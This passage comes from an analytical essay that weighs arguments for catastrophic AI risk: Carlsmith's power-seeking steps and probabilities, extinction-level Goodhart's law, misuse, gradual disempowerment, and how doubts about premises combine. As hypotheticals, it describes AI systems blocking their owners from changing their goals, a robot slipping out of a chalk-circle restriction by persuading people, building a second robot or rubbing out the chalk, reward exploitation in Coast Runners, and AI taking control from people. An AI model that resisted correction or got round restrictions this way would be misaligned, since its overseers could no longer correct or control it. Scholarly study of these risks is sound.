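Carlsmith's argument relies on planning instead of expected utility, so it allows a system's goals to conflict. Suppose a system that runs a port prefers shortening queues to cutting emissions, cutting emissions to preventing accidents, and preventing accidents to shortening queues. No utility function over these three aims can represent those preferences, but a bigger budget would help with all three.

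Goals that change over time are a greater obstacle. Suppose the system wants as many ships as possible to enter the port, now and later, but next month its owners will replace that goal with keeping ships out. Control over the harbour gates would help it pursue either goal. But if it foresees that it would later use the gates against its present goal, it has a reason not to gain lasting control. It might instead try to stop the owners from changing its goal, in which case it would be seeking power after all.

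So the argument still requires some consistency, because systems would have to keep favouring control to disempower people permanently. This requirement is much weaker than the four axioms. A system could meet it even if its preferences had gaps or were cyclic on other matters, or if it were as cautious as Buchak's agent. But without expected utility, as Bostrom's paperclip example showed, the argument no longer predicts how far a system will go. That prediction has to come from evidence about how hard trained systems pursue their goals.

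Another version of the argument relies on selection, so it doesn't require systems to reason about power. Suppose some trading programs spend their profits on running more copies of themselves and others don't. The programs that copy themselves will come to outnumber the rest, whatever their preferences. This assumes that copies inherit the tendency to copy themselves and that nobody intervenes. At present developers mostly decide which systems to copy, so selection favours power-seeking only where developers overlook it or profit from it.

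Carlsmith concedes that planners might never be an important part of the economy, since jobs such as translating languages or classifying proteins don't seem to need planning. But he allows that many interacting systems could together form a planner even if none of them plans. If a company automated its research, purchasing and hiring with separate programs, the combination might have goals even though each program was only a tool.

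### Pushing a measure to the limit

Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Suppose a school divides 30 teaching hours a week between subjects that the government tests and subjects that it doesn't. If *T* hours go to tested subjects, let the value of the timetable to pupils be

$$V(T)=\sqrt{T}+\sqrt{30-T}.$$

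The school starts with 10 hours of tested subjects, which gives a value of 7.63. Increasing this to 15 hours improves test scores and helps pupils, with the value rising to 7.75. Increasing it to 30 improves test scores further, but the value falls to 5.48. The harm comes from a fixed budget, a measure that leaves something out, and enough pressure to raise the measure. Nobody in the example compares gambles, so the axioms about lotteries play no part.

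A bad timetable is a long way from a catastrophe. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine how an argument might get from one to the other. Their hypothesis, "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", is that pursuing virtually any specified goal to the extreme would cause human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but set out a representative argument for it:

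1. People's attempts to specify what they value will be imperfect, because concepts such as happiness and being alive are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. Without further constraints, a system with a misspecified goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it could change almost anything or take it apart for resources.
3. Taken to the extreme, this disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. The system might also kill people to stop them from objecting.
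4. By default, restrictions will fail against a powerful enough system.

To illustrate the last premise, they imagine a robot whose owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot that nobody has told to stay inside, or rub out the chalk.

The axioms don't appear in the argument. The goal only has to rank the system's possible actions so that some come out best, and it doesn't have to concern outcomes. But the second premise is a form of instrumental convergence, and the fourth assumes a system that plans around obstacles. Kovarik and colleagues say they consider only powerful agentic AI. Their argument therefore still assumes agency, and it adds the assumption of extreme optimisation.

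This assumption is demanding. The hypothesis concerns optimisation at the limit, so it doesn't establish how much optimisation would be dangerous or whether anyone could build a system capable of that much. In the school example, the outcome depends on whether the head stops at 15 hours or goes on to 30. Critics of the coherence argument haven't shown that advanced AI would stop early, but they have removed one reason to expect it to optimise to the limit.

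### What a simple model leaves out

Kovarik and colleagues also ask what a formal model would need to test the argument. They use a rocket as an analogy. If someone claims that the rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, a model in which the Moon stays still can't be used to test that claim.

A model of extinction risk must meet several requirements of this kind. It can't treat "help" and "harm" as basic actions, since the difficulty of defining them is part of the argument. The system must be able to take apart nearly anything in the model, and human extinction must be a possible outcome. The model must also give the system at least one way around restrictions, such as other agents that respond flexibly to what it does, or safeguards that are physically part of the world and so open to tampering. In the racing game *Coast Runners*, a program exploited a loophole by learning to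 drive a boat in circles, but nothing in the game represents human extinction.

Turner and colleagues' theorems about power do no better by this standard. In their model, states are labels with no parts, and the agent's reward function lies outside the world it acts in. These simplifications make it possible to prove things about the model, but they also mean the theorems can't show whether an agent would dismantle something people need. Thorstad's Dreamland has the same limitation, so it can't show that an agent would leave people alone.

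Kovarik and colleagues suspect that this problem is general. Each requirement makes a model more complicated, and a model that met them all might be too complicated for experts to find the best strategies and prove that they are best. Experiments might require building the systems whose safety is in question. The risk could then be real but "invisible" to current scientific methods.

The claim that no model can be both adequate and manageable is an unproven conjecture. One suggestion is to break the question into parts that researchers could study separately. If the conjecture is true, the lack of a convincing formal model is only weak evidence of safety, because we would expect to lack one whether or not the hypothesis is true. For the same reason, the lack of a model doesn't support the hypothesis.

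### When people supply the goals

The systems Carlsmith considers dangerous are highly capable, plan ahead and understand power. People can supply the planning and the understanding of power, so a catastrophe might need only the capability to come from a machine. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, had no aims of its own. People chose the target, studied the equipment and planned the attack. A group with far more capable AI might similarly direct it to design a pathogen, or to control a population without relying on soldiers, who could refuse orders.

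The argument from misuse depends on claims about people and their defences rather than the AI's goals. Somebody has to want to do great harm, get access to a capable system and get past its safeguards. Other people's defences then have to fail badly enough that humanity never recovers. Judging by history, some people would almost certainly try, but it is much less clear whether they would succeed on that scale, or how much AI would add to what they can already do.

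The person and the machine together still form an agent, so the argument still assumes agency, but only in the person, where nobody disputes it. It doesn't need to assume expected utility either. Many people's answers to Allais's choices violate expected utility theory, and a dictator who violates it in the same way can still be dangerous.

Human direction also imposes limits, because one person can supervise only so many systems and a conspiracy leaves messages and payments for investigators to find. If the conspiracy succeeded, at least one human would remain in control. That might not count as disempowerment in Carlsmith's sense, in which people lose control to AI systems, but a permanent dictatorship could still destroy humanity's potential.

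### Institutions that stop needing people

Carlsmith sets aside systems that don't seek power partly because the power they already have limits the harm they can do. Gradual disempowerment challenges this reasoning, because people might keep handing such systems more power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave the idea its name in 2025. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. The mechanism runs as follows:

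1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most work, including management and government.
2. Companies that keep people in these roles lose business to companies that don't, so people lose both their wages and their say in economic decisions.
3. States no longer depend on their citizens' labour, which gives them less reason to look after their citizens' interests.
4. AI produces most of what people read and watch. In the past, a culture that made its members unproductive tended to lose out to others, but this check disappears once machines do the work.
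5. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Citizens might ask the state to restrain companies, for example, when the state itself has come to depend on those companies and on AI advice.
6. Eventually people can no longer regain control.

This argument depends on competition and on people failing to cooperate before it is too late. It does not require any AI system to want power.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, objects that the mechanism would leave some people in charge. Even if human wages disappeared, people would own the companies and machines, and AI could invest their income for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition between copies might drive those wages down to the cost of running a copy, or governments could tax them. The result would be extreme inequality between people rather than a loss of control by everyone. The few dozen people running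 the leading states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and good reason to cooperate.

Defenders reply that ownership and taxation depend on the state, which is one of the institutions in doubt. Unlike a worker who loses her savings, a pensioner who loses his pension can't earn more. Formal control can also remain without real power, as when Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the name of a king who has almost no say over it. But this comparison helps the defenders less than it seems to, because British monarchs lost much of their power through civil war and the overthrow of a king, not just through gradual change.

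The reply about leaders is better. A leader might knowingly accept decades of wealth and power in exchange for leaving AI in charge afterward. If enough leaders did, the rest would have to compete with them or lose their influence sooner. But this argument works only if competition outweighs the leaders' interest in keeping control, and nobody has shown how strong the competition would be.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that the convincing versions of the argument need misaligned AI, unless they end with a few people in power. The systems would have to be aligned enough not to seize power, but misaligned enough to keep misleading people or neglecting their interests. This state might not last, because well-behaved systems could help fix the remaining faults. It guesses that total disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration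 of power or a catastrophe due to misalignment. Defenders answer that an AI can do what its developer wants, and so be aligned in the ordinary sense, while serving a company or ministry whose interests have diverged from everyone else's. Much of this disagreement is about whether an AI must do more than its developer wants to count as aligned.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes the argument on sociological grounds. He objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protests, strikes and laws. His examples are the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the strike by American screenwriters that contested the use of AI. He adds that the scenarios assume AI will spread in much the same way everywhere, although the European Union, China and the United States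 have very different institutions.

Jedlička is right that people would probably resist, but his examples don't show that they would win. He acknowledges that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed their work, and people would lose that leverage if the argument is correct. Resistance would have to come early, while employers and governments still depended on those resisting. Jedlička adds that fear of advanced AI could cause violent conflict, so resistance wouldn't guarantee safety.

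### Different catastrophes, different remedies

| Route | Catastrophe | Evidence | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners that seek power | AI systems take control from nearly everyone | Agents that have exceeded their instructions, but little sign of lasting goals | Tests for power-seeking, limits on autonomy, reliable shutdown |
| Extreme pursuit of an imperfect measure | Extinction as a side effect | Many small cases of systems exploiting a measure, none close to this scale | Objectives that people can correct, limits on optimisation |
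| Misuse | Mass death, or permanent rule by a few people | A long record of people misusing technology, but uncertainty about what AI adds | Control of access, monitoring, law enforcement |
| Gradual disempowerment | People lose influence over their institutions | Historical and economic reasoning, with little direct testing | Protection of incomes and political influence, agreements to limit competition |

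The evidence for gradual disempowerment is the hardest to assess, because its central claim is about what institutions would do in conditions that have never existed. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, reports in its profile *Gradual disempowerment* that people disagree about how serious the problem is and that it is uncertain what anyone could do about it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the response would have to come after the technology exists, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

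Some of the remedies conflict. Letting only a few trusted companies run the most capable systems would make misuse by outsiders harder, but it would concentrate power in those companies. A reliable shutdown button would help against a system that seeks power, but it would do little about gradual disempowerment if any company that pressed it lost its customers to a rival.

Because the coherence argument fails, a capable system need not have complete preferences. This leaves room for Thornley's proposal to train gaps into a system's preferences so that it won't resist being switched off. But it doesn't change the likelihood of misuse or gradual disempowerment. A system that never resists its operators would be just as useful to a dictator, and companies would have even less reason to keep employing people instead.

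## How much does a doubtful premise weaken the conclusion?

A doubtful premise weakens the support that an argument gives its conclusion, but the conclusion may have other support. For example, the argument "All fish live in water; whales are fish; so whales live in water" has a false premise and a true conclusion.

The argument about whales is valid, which means that its conclusion must be true if all its premises are. It isn't sound, because a sound argument must also have true premises. Showing that an argument for catastrophic AI risk is unsound removes one reason to expect a catastrophe, but there may be others.

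### False premises and unsupported ones

Suppose a witness tells the police that a suspect was in a shop at noon. If a camera shows the suspect in another town at that time, the claim is false. If the police instead learn that the witness was asleep then, they lose that reason to believe the claim, but the suspect may still have been in the shop. Their confidence in the claim should fall to whatever level the other evidence supports.

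Many objections to the case for AI risk remove a reason to believe the conclusion without showing that it is false. Thornley argues that money pumps don't force a capable agent to have complete preferences, which leaves open whether training will produce systems that have them anyway. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments don't establish that a wide range of agents would seek a catastrophic amount of power, but he doesn't claim to have shown that they wouldn't.

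The claim that only expected-utility maximisers can avoid sure losses is false, because an agent that follows stochastic leximin also avoids them. Evidence about training cannot make the claim true.

### How doubts add up

The philosopher Ernest Adams worked out how much doubt can pass from premises to a conclusion. Let the uncertainty *u* of a statement be the probability that it is false. In a valid argument with premises $P_1$ to $P_n$ and conclusion *C*,

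$$u(C)\le u(P_1)+u(P_2)+\dots+u(P_n).$$

The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the probability that it is false can't exceed the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false.

If an argument has six premises and each is 90 per cent likely, the chance that at least one is false is at most 60 per cent, so the conclusion is at least 40 per cent likely. The chance is that high only if no two premises are ever false together. If the premises are independent, all six are true with probability 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 53 per cent. If they are all true or all false together, that probability is 90 per cent. In each case the conclusion could be more likely than the premises are jointly, since it might be true even if a premise is false.

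### Carlsmith's estimates

In 2021 Carlsmith gave a rough probability for each of his six steps, supposing each time that the earlier steps were true:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| Capable planners with strategic awareness are feasible | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones | 40% | 20.8% |
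| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| They disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Adams's bound guarantees nothing with figures this low, because the uncertainties add up to 215 per cent. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives about a 5 per cent chance that all six steps come true. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the steps.

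The total is the product of the steps' probabilities, so changing one step changes the total in the same proportion. Raising the third step from 40 to 80 per cent doubles the total to 10.3 per cent, while raising the sixth to 100 per cent increases it only to 5.4 per cent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He also reports that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent, partly depending on his mood.

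We can use these figures to see how much particular objections matter. None of the steps mentions expected utility, so refuting the coherence argument changes the total only for someone who used that argument to estimate one of the steps. Doubts about instrumental convergence mainly affect the third and fourth steps. If Thorstad persuaded someone to halve both figures, the total would fall to 1.3 per cent.

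Doubts about agency affect the second step. Carlsmith gave that step a 20 per cent chance of being false, mostly because planning and strategic awareness might not be very useful, for example if collections of specialised systems could do the work instead. Commercial demand for agents has made this less likely. If the first two steps were certain and the other figures stayed the same, the overall probability would be 9.9 per cent.

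Each figure must be conditional on the earlier steps, or the same doubts are counted repeatedly. Carlsmith gives disempowerment a 40 per cent probability if AI systems have already done enormous damage by seeking power. Without that condition, the probability of disempowerment through these steps is 5.4 per cent. Multiplying the figures in the last column of the table, instead of the conditional ones, would give less than 0.003 per cent, because the doubt about the first step would be counted six times.

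For the same reason, evidence about an early step can change a later one. Carlsmith's figure for the third step takes into account that 50 years is a long time in which to make progress on controlling what AI systems want. If capable systems arrive much sooner, the first step becomes more likely, but researchers also have less time, so the third may become more likely too. (Thorstad restates the premises without the conditions. This does his objections no harm, because he doesn't multiply anything.)

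Even if every figure were right, 5 per cent would be a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith notes that somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his steps. The total also leaves out misuse and other catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking AI. Still, he says he would be much less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned one of his premises was false.

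### When the argument itself may be flawed

A calculation can also go wrong in ways that its own figures don't reflect. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let *s* be the probability that the argument is sound, $r_1$ the risk of catastrophe if it is, and $r_0$ the risk if it isn't. The risk we want to know is then

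$$r=s\,r_1+(1-s)\,r_0.$$

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, based on a statistical model of medical research, that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if every journal faced the scrutiny that leading journals do. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Serious errors also occur in engineering. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

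Ord and colleagues were concerned with reassuring calculations, such as those about the safety of particle colliders, but the formula applies equally to alarming ones. Take an argument that would make an AI catastrophe certain if it were sound. Suppose we think it has a 20 per cent chance of being sound, and that the risk is 5 per cent if it isn't. The overall risk is

$$0.20\times 1+0.80\times 0.05=0.24.$$

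Halving the argument's chance of being sound lowers the overall risk of catastrophe from 24 per cent to 14.5 per cent, and refuting it completely lowers the risk to 5 per cent. The remaining 5 per cent doesn't depend on this argument, so it needs separate evidence, for example about misuse or gradual disempowerment. The overall risk also depends on how much the argument would prove if it were sound. If it showed only a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, the overall risk would be 14 per cent instead of 24.

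The same reasoning limits how much an argument for safety can reassure us. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* points out that an argument we are 99 per cent confident in can reduce a probability by at most a factor of 100. Someone who thought an AI catastrophe 10 per cent likely, then read a proof of safety and was 90 per cent confident in it, should still think catastrophe about 1 per cent likely. This assumes that she would return to 10 per cent if the proof failed.

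Ord and colleagues note that the correction matters most when an argument gives an extreme probability. It would make little difference to Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent. If there were a 10 per cent chance that his reasoning was worthless, and the risk in that case were 3 per cent, the estimate would fall only to 4.8 per cent. The correction would be much larger for a claim that an AI catastrophe is almost certain or almost impossible.

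A second, independent argument makes it less likely that every argument for a conclusion is flawed. If two independent arguments each have a 20 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 4 per cent. But arguments about AI risk often share premises. Carlsmith's argument and the one that Kovarik and colleagues set out both rely on a form of instrumental convergence, so an error there would weaken both.

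### Long chains and vivid stories

Splitting an argument into steps can itself distort the final estimate. People may be reluctant to say they are 95 per cent sure of anything about the future. Someone who gave 80 per cent to every step would put a six-step story at 26 per cent, but the same story at 7 per cent if it were split into twelve steps. Carlsmith mentions this worry, citing Yudkowsky, who calls the mistake the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith adds that it is hard to imagine properly that the earlier steps have come true, so people may treat the steps as less closely connected than they are.

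The usual reply is that a short argument can leave many of its assumptions unstated. "A rogue AI breaks into a bank, hires a laboratory and releases a virus" sounds like one event but requires several, and each added detail can only make the story less likely. Carlsmith makes this point about arguments compressed into very few premises, and notes that some events do require many conditions. He also suspects that visions of the future as specific as his own are usually wrong.

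As a partial check, he restated his case in three steps, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again multiply to about 5 per cent. He also asked how likely people are to avoid each step, and got about 95 per cent for avoiding catastrophe. He had tried to make all these figures agree, so they show that his opinions are consistent but provide little independent support for the estimate.

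In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from the other end and ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive. They describe four possibilities:

- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

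They treat these as four layers of protection and estimate how likely each is to work if the earlier ones have failed. Humanity is lost only if all four fail. They describe a separate difficulty for each layer. A ban, for example, would need worldwide agreement even though each country stands to gain from advanced AI. Detection would have to keep working for thousands of years, and a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year would add up to about 63 per cent over a thousand years.

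This approach still multiplies probabilities, so it doesn't remove the problem of long chains. Someone who answered "50 per cent" to every question would get a 1.6 per cent chance of catastrophe from Carlsmith's six steps and 6.3 per cent from the four layers, only because the number of questions differs. Real answers are also hard to compare. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, while Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the next few thousand years and don't count a loss of political control as a failure to survive if people keep a good deal of autonomy in their own lives.

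In a reply to *AI Survival Stories*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh doubts that one working layer is enough. She argues that even if AI stopped improving, its use throughout banks, armies and governments could slowly make those systems fragile until some shock brought them down together. She compares this with a financial crisis, which can happen without any single powerful bank causing it. If she is right, the calculation should include a separate term for dangers that remain after AI stops improving.

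### Who has to prove what?

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive instead of just criticising stories about its destruction. This is useful when a sceptic is relying on an unexamined assumption, such as that governments would agree on a ban. But changing the question doesn't add evidence, and the approach starts by supposing that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity unless something prevents it. Thorstad disputes that most such systems would want that much power. If he is right, the third layer is very likely to work.

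Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who warn of catastrophe. He points to the international summit that Britain held in 2023, a California bill, and more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received to work on existential risk from AI. He thinks so much concern requires a correspondingly strong argument. He also notes that this money and attention could go to problems such as poverty and global health.

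Tarsney, by contrast, remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking would be worrying enough. The two apply different standards. Someone who claims that AI systems will probably seek catastrophic power needs an argument that makes this probable, but precautions may be justified as long as the danger isn't very unlikely, just as a homeowner can sensibly buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

Tarsney's standard is the better one for deciding whether to take precautions, but we still need evidence. A 50 per cent chance of power-seeking doesn't imply a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. If Carlsmith's fourth step had a probability of 50 per cent instead of 65, his total would be about 4 per cent. Nobody has ruled out a great many other imaginable disasters either, so someone still has to justify a figure of 4 per cent rather than one in a million.

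More burdensome precautions need stronger evidence to justify them. Testing a system for power-seeking before release is less burdensome than a worldwide ban on research, so weaker evidence can justify it. If a test would be worthwhile at a risk of one in a thousand, developers don't need to wait for philosophers to agree about instrumental convergence before running it.

The answer can also depend on how people group their decisions. Vredenburgh discusses the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that decision-makers should avoid policies with a large enough chance of very serious harm. Suppose each new AI system carries an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of such harm. A regulator who considers one release at a time may approve every one of them. But over a hundred releases the total risk is about 9.5 per cent, which the same regulator might refuse to accept. The principle doesn't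 determine whether to consider one release or the whole series.

### Which premises divide the disputants

People who disagree publicly about existential risk seem to differ more over how AI will develop than over values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract guests' reasoning from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired optimists with pessimists and looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the pair settled their other differences.

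Claims about causes, such as whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain a bad one, made up 40.1 per cent of these root disagreements. Forecasts made up 25.7 per cent, current facts 19.0 per cent and values 11.1 per cent. Speakers mentioned facts much more often than they disagreed about them. They also differed in their assumptions about AI's goals. The most common mechanism on the pessimistic side was a misaligned superintelligence pursuing goals that leave no room for people. One optimistic answer was that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to harm, because people design it and it doesn't evolve.

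The evidence comes from a single podcast and covers only what guests said or seemed to assume. Human coders checked the extracted reasoning for a sample of thirty speakers. About three-quarters of all conclusions, including those on other AI topics, relied on at least one premise that the speaker hadn't stated and the language models supplied.

Only 6.1 per cent of the conclusions rested on more than one chain of reasoning, although a single chain could contain several routes to its conclusion. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. All his premises form one nested argument, so refuting one could leave his conclusion without support. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued by three parallel routes that catastrophic risks are manageable. Refuting one would leave the other two, though three weak routes can still give less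 support than one strong argument.
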